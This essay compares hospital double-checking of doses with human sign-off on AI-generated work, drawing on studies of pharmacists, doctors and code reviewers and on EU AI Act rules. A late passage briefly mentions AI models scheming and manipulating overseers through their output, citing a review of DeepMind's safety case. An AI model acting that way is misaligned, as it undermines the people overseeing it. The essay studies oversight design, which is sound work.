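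The size of a trial comparing single-checking with double-checking depends heavily on how many extra errors the trial would tolerate. Suppose that 10% of doses contain an error under double-checking. To show that single-checking adds no more than two errors per 100 doses, a trial would need about 3,500 doses in each group. To show that it adds no more than one, the trial would need about 14,000. Both numbers would be higher in practice because each nurse gives many doses, so the doses are not independent. Tolerating more extra errors makes the trial smaller, but could mean accepting a policy that causes more of them. The trial would also count a late vitamin and a tenfold overdose of morphine as one error each, so single-checking could pass the test and still be the wrong policy for the medicines that worry ISMP.

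The programme also has to address responsibility, because ISMP reports that many practitioners see the double-check mainly as a way to share it. Halligan, Baxter and colleagues expect some nurses to be more anxious about losing the double-check, including the newly qualified, those who trained abroad and those from ethnic minorities, who face more disciplinary action after incidents. In their protocol, Fylan and colleagues therefore ask hospital leaders to commit to a no-blame culture. If leaders break that commitment, nurses who check alone will have a good reason not to report their mistakes.

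### What could take the second nurse's place

Hospitals that drop the second nurse usually rely on something else, and each alternative leaves different errors uncaught.

| Safeguard | Errors it suits | Errors that get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan at the bedside | Wrong drug or wrong patient | A wrong order, or a mix-up after the scan |
| Pump with programmed dose limits | A rate far outside the usual range | A wrong rate within the limits, or the wrong drug in the bag |
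| Dose prepared in the pharmacy | Slips in calculating and drawing up on the ward | A pharmacy mistake, possibly in many syringes |
| One nurse checking twice | Random slips | Anything she misreads the same way again |
| Second check when the nurse asks | Doses she has doubts about | Errors she is sure are right |

Barcode scanning is the strongest candidate to replace the second nurse for routine doses. But a scanner compares the dose with the order and can't show whether the order makes sense. Patient Safety Solutions describes a doctor who ordered 100 units of insulin for a patient who needed 10. The nurse scanned the drug and the patient's bracelet, and the computer approved both. She began to doubt the dose only after the injection, then tested the patient's blood sugar and gave glucose.

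A mix-up can also happen after the scan. Lean Blog retells an insulin case from an anonymous online account, which the blogger could not verify. In that case, the first nurse scanned the insulin and a diuretic, then drew each into the syringe meant for the other. In the same online discussion, an Australian nurse described a procedure that would catch this error, in which two nurses look at the vial, say the drug and dose aloud, and watch as one of them draws it up. In this primed double-check, the second nurse has to give up some of her independence to see the step where the mix-up could happen.

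Pharmacy preparation moves dose calculation and syringe filling off the ward and gives the checker a quieter place to work, but a single pharmacy error can reach several patients. Lean Blog reports that in August 2026, four patients at a Nashville hospital received potassium phosphate instead of mepivacaine, a local anaesthetic, after a pharmacy technician filled syringes with the wrong drug and labelled them as mepivacaine. The pharmacy's system allowed technicians to bypass barcode scanning. A nurse who read or scanned the label would have found nothing wrong.

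One nurse can check twice with little effort and without a colleague. ISMP considers this valuable when hours or days separate the two checks. A ward nurse has only minutes, so she would do better to check a different way than to repeat the same steps. In the invented morphine case, she could work backwards from the syringe. It holds 1.2 mL at 10 mg/mL, which is 12 mg, or 1 mg/kg for the 12 kg child, ten times the ordered 0.1 mg/kg.

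Westbrook favours checks made at the nurse's own request, and the Michigan unit adopted them. A year after the change, 92% of the unit's nurses said they felt encouraged to ask questions. The weakness is that a nurse who is sure of a wrong calculation won't ask for a check. A hospital can reduce this problem by naming situations in which she must ask, however sure she is. Four of the 82 English trusts, for example, require a double-check when the nurse is unfamiliar with the medicine.

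None of these fully covers an infusion, where a nurse can enter a wrong but plausible rate or connect the line to the wrong port. ISMP thinks a second person may be the best safeguard there. Patient Safety Solutions says the same of some chemotherapy pumps, though it has described accidents that happened despite a double-check. A workable rule is to drop the second nurse where another safeguard catches the same error at least as well, which is probably true of a scanned, ready-made tablet but not yet of a morphine infusion. Lean Blog's stricter rule is to keep an inspection until something else makes the error impossible. Hospitals could drop few checks under that rule, because even scanning only makes some errors less likely.

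## What happens when the work being checked comes from a machine?

People who check a machine's work miss some of its mistakes, and sometimes miss more than people doing the same job unaided. The person and the machine together can still make fewer mistakes than either would alone, because the machine catches things that people overlook. A study that counts only the missed mistakes therefore makes the arrangement look dangerous, while one that reports only the combined score can hide that the person is checking less carefully.

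### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, extended the Berlin research on loafing from human partners to a robot. They asked 42 students to find cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 pictures of circuit boards, which took about an hour and a half. One group worked alone. The other received pictures that a robot arm had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects. The researchers told this group to look for defects the robot had missed and remove any wrong marks. The robot could not inspect anything, and the researchers had prepared the marks themselves. The marks showed every defect for the first three quarters of the session, but left out five of the 24 defects in the last quarter.

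People working alone found an average of 4.23 of the five defects the robot missed, so they overlooked 15%. People working after the robot found 3.30 and overlooked 34%. The evidence is weaker than the published p-value of 0.029 suggests. That value apparently comes from a test for a difference only in the predicted direction, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.07. Students also signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, only one of which mentioned a robot, so the groups may have differed from the start.

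Each picture stayed blurred except where the participant moved a small sharpening window with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of it people looked at and for how long. The two groups barely differed on either measure: both uncovered about 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds a picture to 11. Both also reported trying hard and feeling responsible for the task.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that people working after the robot kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. They cite an earlier experiment in which people using an automated assistant opened the information that revealed an error and still missed it. If this explanation is right, a manager can't use the time reviewers spend to tell whether they are paying attention. But the researchers inferred the lapse in attention from the missed defects rather than measuring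 it.

The rarity of missed defects could also explain the difference. By the last quarter, people working alone had found dozens of defects, while people working after the robot had gone through 240 pictures without seeing one it had missed. This second group had less practice at spotting defects and less reason to expect one. Testing a third group, working alone on boards with almost no defects, would show whether the robot or the rarity of defects caused the difference. Anyone who reviews a reliable machine's work will be working after a machine and will rarely see an error it missed.

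Despite the lapse, the robot and the person together did better than either alone. The marks showed 91 of the 96 defects (95%), and people working alone found about 80%. If nobody removed a correct mark, the second group's total was about 94.3 defects, or 98%. If they had searched as well as the people working alone, the total would have been 95.2. Because of the lapse, they therefore missed about one more defect in 96, which matters far more if the missed item is a tenfold overdose than if it is a flaw in a cheap circuit board.

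### Pharmacists advised by pill-recognition software

A group at the University of Michigan has studied a task closer to a medication check. Before a prescription leaves a pharmacy, a pharmacist compares the pills in the vial with a reference picture of the right drug. The group's software identifies pills from a photograph of the vial and shows whether their imprint, colour, shape and score line match the prescription.

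In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists each checked 100 vials with the software's advice on the screen and 100 different vials without it. Half saw plain advice, shown as ticks and crosses, and the other half also saw a chart of the software's confidence. The advice appeared beside the pictures from the start, making this the machine equivalent of a primed double-check.

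The software normally identifies about 98.5% of pills correctly, but the researchers deliberately included a larger share of its mistakes, so its advice was right for only 82 of the 100 vials. It wrongly advised rejecting 16 good vials and accepting two misfilled ones. The table combines the published rates for each kind of vial. The row for the software alone shows the result if a pharmacist followed all its advice without looking at the vials.

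| Who decided | Misfilled vials caught, of 24 | Good vials wrongly rejected, of 76 | Right decisions, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 19.5 | 4.1 | 91.3 |
| Software alone | 22 | 16 | 82 |
| Pharmacist with plain advice | 21.7 | 3.5 | 94.2 |
| Pharmacist with advice and confidence chart | 22.8 | 5.7 | 93.1 |

Across all the vials, pharmacists who had the software's advice made more correct decisions than pharmacists alone or the software alone. On misfilled vials, which can hurt patients, pharmacists given plain advice did no better than the software alone, because they dismissed 8% of its correct warnings. Pharmacists who saw the confidence chart dismissed 4%.

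The worst case for a patient is software that approves the wrong drug. When that happened, pharmacists accepted the vial 23% of the time with plain advice and 17% of the time with the confidence chart. Pharmacists working alone accepted 19% of misfilled vials. Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the software's confidence protects against bad advice. But each pharmacist met this situation only twice, so the difference is between seven wrong decisions out of 30 with plain advice and five out of 30 with the chart. The trial can't show whether a wrong approval made pharmacists any worse than they are alone.

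The evidence about wrong warnings is stronger, because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. Without the software, pharmacists rejected about 5% of good vials. When the software wrongly advised rejecting a good vial, they rejected 19% with plain advice and 14% with the confidence chart. These mistakes waste time more than they endanger patients, since somebody has to refill a vial that was already right. Part of the increase could come from the pictures, because the unaided trials used different ones, and pills that confuse the software may also confuse people.

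The software's unusually high error rate probably kept the pharmacists alert. In a working pharmacy, they would see a long run of correct advice, as the circuit-board inspectors did, and might then miss a larger share of the mistakes. The software would also make far fewer mistakes, and the trial does not show whether more or fewer would get through overall.

*Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports eye-tracking data from what appears to be the same trial. Between 19% and 26% of the pharmacists' fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) fell on the software's advice. But they fixated on the picture of the filled vial as often as they did without advice, and they looked at both pictures for longer when the advice was wrong. This is mildly reassuring, although the inspectors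 who missed the robot's errors also kept looking.

The two papers conflict on speed. Lester and colleagues recorded faster decisions with the confidence chart than with plain advice, while Tsai and colleagues found that the chart made pharmacists spend longer on the pictures.

Whether a reviewer can check the advice may matter more than how much advice there is. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* compared people reading chest X-rays with AI advice, some of whom also got explanations they could check against the image. When the advice was wrong, readers with these explanations looked back and forth between the advice and the X-ray more often than readers without them, and were less likely to adopt the advice without checking. They also rejected wrong advice more often, but the researchers treat that as background, not as a finding.

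### Software as the second checker

The Michigan group has also tried the opposite order. In Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026), *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition*, 50 pharmacists checked 100 vials with the software's result hidden. If their decision differed from the software's, a message asked them to confirm or change it; otherwise, nothing happened. This comes close to an independent double-check, with the pharmacist as first checker and the software as second. The same pharmacists also checked 100 vials with the advice on screen from the start and 100 with no software.

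Kim and colleagues studied how much pharmacists trusted the software, not how many errors the pharmacists let through in the end. But their counts show how often the pharmacist's first decision and the software's result were right, and therefore how much a software second checker could contribute.

| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's first decision right | 3,692 | 837 |
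| Pharmacist's first decision wrong | 194 | 51 |

The pharmacists' first decision was wrong for 245 of 4,774 vials, about 5%. The software disagreed with 194 of those decisions, or 79%. If the pharmacists had corrected all 194 and ignored every mistaken message, 51 wrong decisions would have remained.

But the software also challenged 837 correct decisions, so four out of five messages were mistaken. If the pharmacists had accepted 23% of the mistaken messages, they would have added as many errors as the correct messages removed. The share of mistaken messages was this high, again, because the software's accuracy had been lowered. At its normal accuracy of 98.5%, with pharmacists still wrong 5% of the time, about three in four messages would be right.

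Most of the mistaken messages concerned good vials, so giving way would have meant an unnecessary refill. In 68 cases, however, the pharmacist had correctly rejected a misfilled vial and the software's result favoured accepting it. (This breakdown assumes that two row labels in the paper's table have changed places. As printed, they don't fit the number of vials of each kind that the pharmacists checked.)

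On the same reading, the counts help explain how pharmacists reacted to wrong warnings in the earlier trial. In the later experiment, when the software wrongly rejected a good vial but its result was still hidden, pharmacists made the right decision 96% of the time (769 of 798). In the trial by Lester and colleagues, where the wrong warning was already on the screen, pharmacists were right only 81% to 86% of the time. Those in the later experiment received feedback after each vial, which may have made them more accurate. But the size of the gap suggests that the visible warning, rather than the difficulty of the pictures, caused most of the errors in the earlier trial.

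Even when the software's results were hidden from them, pharmacists were more likely to miss the misfilled vials that the software had also missed. They missed 24% of those vials (22 of 90) and 9% of the misfilled vials that the software caught (95 of 1,045). The likely reason is that some pills look alike. Among the pictures in the experiment, 93% of the software's mistakes involved pills of the same colour and shape, which are also hard for people to tell apart.

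Even so, pharmacists and the software missed the same errors less often than two nurses did. When a pharmacist missed a misfilled vial, the software also missed it 19% of the time (22 of 117). Figures from the March 2026 simulation trial imply that the second nurse missed about two-thirds of what the first had missed. The comparison is loose, because the Michigan researchers chose how many of the software's mistakes to include, and a pill in a photograph is easier to check than a dose. But it fits the argument that a second check helps most when it works differently from the first.

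Whether pharmacists would act on the messages is a separate question. After every vial, they rated their trust in the software on a scale from 0 to 100. Trust rose by an average of about 3 points after a correct result and fell by about 16 after a wrong one, so a few wrong messages could cancel the trust gained from many correct ones. Kim and colleagues also cite two experiments with conflicting results on whether AI advice should come before or after a person's own judgement. Yin and colleagues found that doctors made more accurate diagnoses when the advice came after their own first judgement. Fogliato and colleagues found that veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the advice first, and that those who decided first rarely changed their minds.

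### Doctors reviewing drafts from a language model

A pharmacist can check a vial against a reference picture, but a doctor checking a draft reply to a patient has to notice what is false or missing by comparing it with the patient's record and her own knowledge.

Biro and colleagues (2025) gave primary care doctors AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, some of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the doctors sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the participants failed to deal properly with the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed two-thirds of the erroneous drafts on average. The last two figures agree if about 20 doctors took part.

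If about 40% of the doctors sent an erroneous draft unedited and about 70% left the error in, then roughly 30% edited the draft and still missed the error. An edit is therefore poor evidence that a doctor has checked the content, just as a second nurse's signature is poor evidence that the nurse has recalculated the dose. The doctors were largely unaware of the problem, as 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload and 75% considered them safe.

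The two-thirds miss rate measures only the share of the machine's errors that got through. Doctors also make mistakes when they write their own replies, and such an experiment can't measure how often unless some participants answer the same messages unaided. The miss rate also doesn't show whether doctors send better replies with a draft than without one. A draft might include a useful warning that a hurried doctor would have left out.

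In ordinary practice, clinicians use few AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the audit logs of 75 clinicians at a large New York health system from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received an answer, so clinicians had extra text to look at for no benefit.

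*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports the same low use in live pilots, where clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. This seems to contradict the experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which many drafts were left unedited. The difference may be that clinicians at work can ignore a bad draft and write their own reply, so they probably use the drafts that already look right. This protects patients from obvious errors but not from plausible ones, which are the most likely to be missed both when clinicians choose a draft and when they edit it.

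Drafts can also fail to save enough time to make checking them worthwhile. Shryock, in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, reports on a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers built a tool to measure how closely AI replies matched what doctors would write. The drafts were often too long, left out follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. The tool estimates how much editing a draft would need, so it can't show how much of that editing a busy doctor would do.

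### When there is more to review than people can read

In the experiments, the researchers decided how many items each person reviewed. At work, the amount to check grows with the machine's output, and the number of reviewers may not keep up. The best-documented case is in software, where programmers submit each change as a "pull request" that a colleague normally reviews before it is added to the shared code.

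*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI tools to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company reached it ten months later, by which time AI tools had written about 90% of the pull requests.

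| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. With twice the load and the same working day, reviewers probably didn't read everything as closely as before. The smaller share of pull requests with comments doesn't prove this, because a reviewer may read carefully and approve without commenting.

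Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written ones were as likely to receive a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion. Review thinned across the company, not only for AI-written code, which suggests that volume was the cause.

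*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations. Humans reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, but the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a small number of prolific users may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many coding agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so the agents can explain only part of the low rate.

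Nobody at the company counted how many errors the reviewers let through, so the study can't show that the thinner review did harm. The share of pull requests completed stayed roughly flat, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss hidden defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

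The figures may also have stayed flat because the earlier human reviews had not been catching much. The same doubt arises when a ward drops a second check and sees no rise in reported errors. The automated reviews could have made up for the lost human ones, but the study did not measure what they caught. If the reviewing software and the writing software tend to make the same mistakes, the 84% coverage would protect the company less than it appears to.

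## Which hospital findings carry over to human sign-off on AI-generated work?

The finding that carries over best is that a signature does not prove an independent check. The explanations for why two checks catch fewer errors than expected also carry over, but the percentages measured with nurses do not. The finding that people ease off when a colleague will check after them applies less to an AI system than to the person who uses it to produce work for a reviewer.

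### Signing a finished answer

Priming is normally part of the procedure in AI sign-off, whereas a nurse who primes her colleague is departing from it. The reviewer opens a finished diagnosis, report or piece of code, so she knows the proposed answer before she has thought about the problem. Even if she reads every line carefully, she is doing the equivalent of a primed double-check. Her approval looks the same whether she worked through the problem or skimmed the text.

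Knowing about the danger does not seem to be enough. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a randomised trial in which physicians had received 20 hours of training in AI literacy. When a language model gave them wrong recommendations, their accuracy still fell by 14 to 18 percentage points.

Independent checking is harder to apply to AI-generated work. A second nurse can usually work out a child's dose from the order in a few minutes, but a reviewer checking an AI-written report independently would have to write the report herself, which would remove most of the reason for using AI. Full independence is therefore practical mainly where the answer is short, such as a dose, a diagnosis or a yes-or-no decision. With longer work, she could still work out the main conclusion or the most important figures before reading the draft. Reading a finished draft also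 has some value, just as the primed checks that Sydney nurses asked for may have prevented some errors.

A person who answers first can influence the model's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which doctors worked with a language model. When the model answered second, it reproduced every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. The gap is large, though the sample is small. An organisation that wants two independent opinions should hide the person's answer from the model and the model's answer from the person.

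### Errors that both of them miss

The reasoning about shared misses applies to any checker, human or machine. But the conditional miss rate of about two-thirds in the March 2026 simulation trial depends on the nurses, the medicines and the planted errors, so it can't be used as an estimate for a lawyer checking a contract drafted by a language model.

Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure the overlap on its own cases before it adopts a model. The clinician records her diagnosis without seeing the model's, the model works from the same information, and evaluators score both against a reference answer. Their invented example has 1,000 cases:

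| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 95 cases and the model in 75. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about seven cases, but both are wrong in 15. Amoei and colleagues conclude that the hospital can't count on the errors being independent. They suggest setting a limit in advance, for example that shared errors may not exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance.

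That limit looks too strict. In the same example, the model is right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician gets wrong, so it could still be a very useful second check. Amoei and colleagues also calculate that a pair whose errors are independent would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000. A hospital would learn more from the number and severity of shared errors than from the ratio. However, the model can correct those 80 errors only if the clinician recognises that it is right, and she also has to reject its answer in the 60 cases where it is wrong.

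A person and a model may well share fewer errors than two nurses, who learn similar routines and read the same label in the same light. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, argues that human reviewers and generative models learn from different data, by different processes and towards different goals. Its evidence includes altered images that reliably fool image-recognition software but affect people only when they have very little time to look. Amoei and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, in which physicians and language models diagnosed the same 2,133 written cases. The physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from each other.

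But some cases are hard for both people and AI. Amoei and colleagues cite a study of mammograms in which the lesions that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. A language model may also pick up misleading rules of thumb from the human writing it learns from. An organisation has to measure how much a person's errors and a model's errors overlap on a given task, and measure again if it changes the model.

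A reviewer can lose the advantage of being different if she asks a similar model whether the draft is right. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) gives the arithmetic for checkers whose misses are correlated. If *n* checkers have a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. The formula measures how much an average of their verdicts varies. At a correlation of 0.5, five checkers are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of checkers is ever worth more than two. The same correlation also affects the chance that both of two checkers miss an error. If each misses 30% of errors, two unrelated checkers would both miss 9%, but with a correlation of 0.5 they would both miss 19.5%.

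If a reviewer's chatbot agrees with an AI-generated draft, she may feel that a second, independent source has confirmed it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this correlation neglect, and shows mathematically that a person who treats overlapping sources as independent counts the shared evidence twice. The paper assumes that people make this mistake, so it shows the mistake's effect but not how common it is.

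Adding human reviewers may help less if they all start from the same AI text. In a pilot described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The shared critique could explain the closer agreement, but so could chance, since there were only four ratings of one paper. When the researchers had the model review its own critique, it found no faults.

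### Who eases off?

When a person reviews a language model's output, the model is in the first checker's position. But by default it isn't trying to save effort or trusting a colleague to catch its mistakes, so applying social loafing to the model itself stretches the analogy too far.

The closer match is the person who uses the model. Suppose an analyst asks a language model for a market report, skims it and sends it to her manager for approval. She may check it lightly because the manager will read it, while the manager sees her name on it and assumes that she has checked it. Both approve the report, perhaps without either of them really checking it. This resembles the medicine checks in Gerry Armitage's interviews, where each of two people counted on the other to be thorough.

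In the study by He and colleagues, reviewers wrote extra comments on AI-written code, perhaps because developers left more for them to find. But reviewers may also have looked harder at code they knew came from AI. A proper test would copy the nursing trial by having the same people check AI drafts with planted errors, once as the only checker and once expecting a reviewer, and counting the errors they caught each time.

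Hospital research covers honest mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, so it offers no estimate of how often a reviewer would catch work designed to pass the check. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims of their own. The reviewers considered the comparison between AI systems and human employees weak, partly because AI systems work faster and are more likely to fail in the same way at the same time. They also listed manipulation by a model's output among the ways human oversight can fail.

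### Volume, fluent errors and the missing order

The number of patients limits how many doses a ward gives, but nothing similar limits how much text or code an AI system can produce. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of changes per reviewer doubled and the changes were also larger, so the amount of code to read probably more than doubled. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes two camps that have formed in response. One sees human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from benefiting from AI, and the software company StrongDM even instructs its coding agents that humans must not review code. The other wants people involved at every step. Some developers propose human review only for selected concerns, which is close to ISMP's position on double-checks.

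AI errors can also be harder to notice, because a language model's wrong answer may come with no clue like the oversized syringe in the morphine case. Amoei and colleagues point out that an invented reference or a confident wrong answer reads much like a correct one.

The largest difference may be that a nurse can compare the dose with a written order, while much AI-generated work has no equivalent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on code review, argues that without a written specification, a reviewer can only compare the code with itself, not with what somebody wanted. Having another company's model review the code makes shared errors less likely but does not supply the missing specification.

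The Toronto chemotherapy nurses did well when they could compare a pump setting with the order, but failed when they had to judge the order itself. A reviewer with nothing to check AI-generated text against has to rely on that kind of judgement for the whole text.

An organisation can reduce the problem by writing the equivalent of a medication order before anyone runs the model. For a summary of a patient's record, this could be a list of the facts that must appear and the source of each. Writing the list takes time, and checking the summary against it won't catch a mistake in the list itself, just as checking a dose against the order won't catch a child's weight entered in pounds instead of kilograms.

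### What to borrow, and what it costs

An organisation could plant errors to measure what share of mistakes its reviewers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a similar test, in which people oversee an AI system for a set time and researchers count how many faulty outputs the overseers detect. Such tests need staff who can design studies, and Langer and colleagues warn that results from one setting may not apply in another.

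Measuring a reviewer's catch rate also takes more planted errors than it might seem. If she catches 16 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. If she catches 160 of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. An organisation that plants one error in every 50 items, to keep errors rare, needs 10,000 items to plant 200. It must also remove every planted error that the reviewer misses, and it learns only about the kinds of error it thought to plant.

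It takes less work to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes this for accountants who use a language model. The software would hide the model's answer until the accountant has entered her conclusion, the main evidence and her confidence from 0 to 100%. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the model or make the accountant cling to a wrong first estimate.

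An experiment with pathology images suggests that an AI would still influence a reviewer who makes her own judgement first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people estimated the share of tumour cells in an image, then saw an AI estimate and gave a final answer. For every ten points higher the AI estimate was, the final answer was about four points higher, or about five under time pressure. People gave their own first estimate slightly more weight than the AI's. They moved towards the AI estimate whether or not that improved their answer.

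The recorded answer is still useful because it shows what the reviewer thought before she saw the AI's answer and lets the organisation count shared errors. But she has to do part of the work twice, and busy reviewers may type in a careless estimate just to get to the AI's answer, much as the cancer nurses in Singapore ticked boxes. Disagreements also take time to resolve. Amoei and colleagues want an independent second clinician to settle them, and in their example the clinician and the model would disagree in at least 140 of the 1,000 cases.

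Individual feedback kept people checking in the Berlin experiments, but it requires knowing the right answer, which is usually unknown in ordinary work unless errors have been planted. A reviewer who knows that only her misses count may flag everything, so the score must also count false alarms. She may also see the score as surveillance, particularly if managers use it to discipline staff. An organisation could show each reviewer's results only to her and judge the process by the totals.

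Reviewing only selected items saves the most time, but its success depends on how well they are selected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for America's food-aid programme, with staff either reviewing only the cases that an AI system flagged or also doing some ordinary review.

| Share of detectable errors that the AI flags | Jurisdictions reaching the target, flagged cases only | Jurisdictions reaching the target, with ordinary review added |
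|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Ordinary review helped even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, because reviewers can find errors in cases the AI does not flag. These results come from assumed rates, and the payments were not AI-generated work. But the results suggest that reviewing only flagged items has the same weakness as double-checking only at a nurse's request, since errors in the other cases go unchecked. Reviewing a random sample of the unflagged items would help estimate how many errors are missed.

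A model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to how much human review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 items. The second system was probably better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful.

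### The EU's rule that two people must check

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires something similar to a hospital double-check for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Recital 17 defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. The definition excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

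The rule does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 without changing the wording of Article 14. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Systems already on the market by the new date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company can keep selling the same unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

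The Act also allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. Some of the most serious consequences of a wrong match arise in these areas.

Article 14(5) requires separate verification, but it does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's verdict. Both will normally know that the system has declared a match, so even two people in separate rooms are primed to agree with it. According to the AI Act's *Recital 73*, which gives the lawmakers' reasons, the system's operator can be one of the two, and automatic log entries can be enough to record both verifications. Two officers who only press "confirm" would therefore produce a log that looks complete, as the doubly signed records in Derby did.

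The two officers are also likely to miss the same errors. Face-matching software picks out people who look alike, so both officers will often find a wrong match hard to reject. And because they check only the matches, they can't catch a wanted person the system failed to recognise.

In other respects, the task covered by the rule suits double-checking better than most AI work does. The reviewers have two images to compare, which gives them the equivalent of a written order. Each answers yes or no, and the software could record both answers before showing either reviewer the other's. It could also mix in decoy pairs, images of two different people, and count how many each reviewer wrongly accepts. The decoys would take up staff time, and the software would have to reveal them before anyone acted on them. Waiting for a second verdict could also give the right person time to leave.

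Decoys would help with enforcement too. Article 14 requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), by Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, argues that this bias is hard to prove, partly because the correct outcome of many decisions is unknown. Decoys avoid this problem because their correct outcome is known in advance. Langer and colleagues expect regulators to choose something between a checklist and an empirical test of whether oversight works. Two log entries would satisfy a checklist that requires only that two people confirm the match, but not one that also requires a count of the decoys they rejected.
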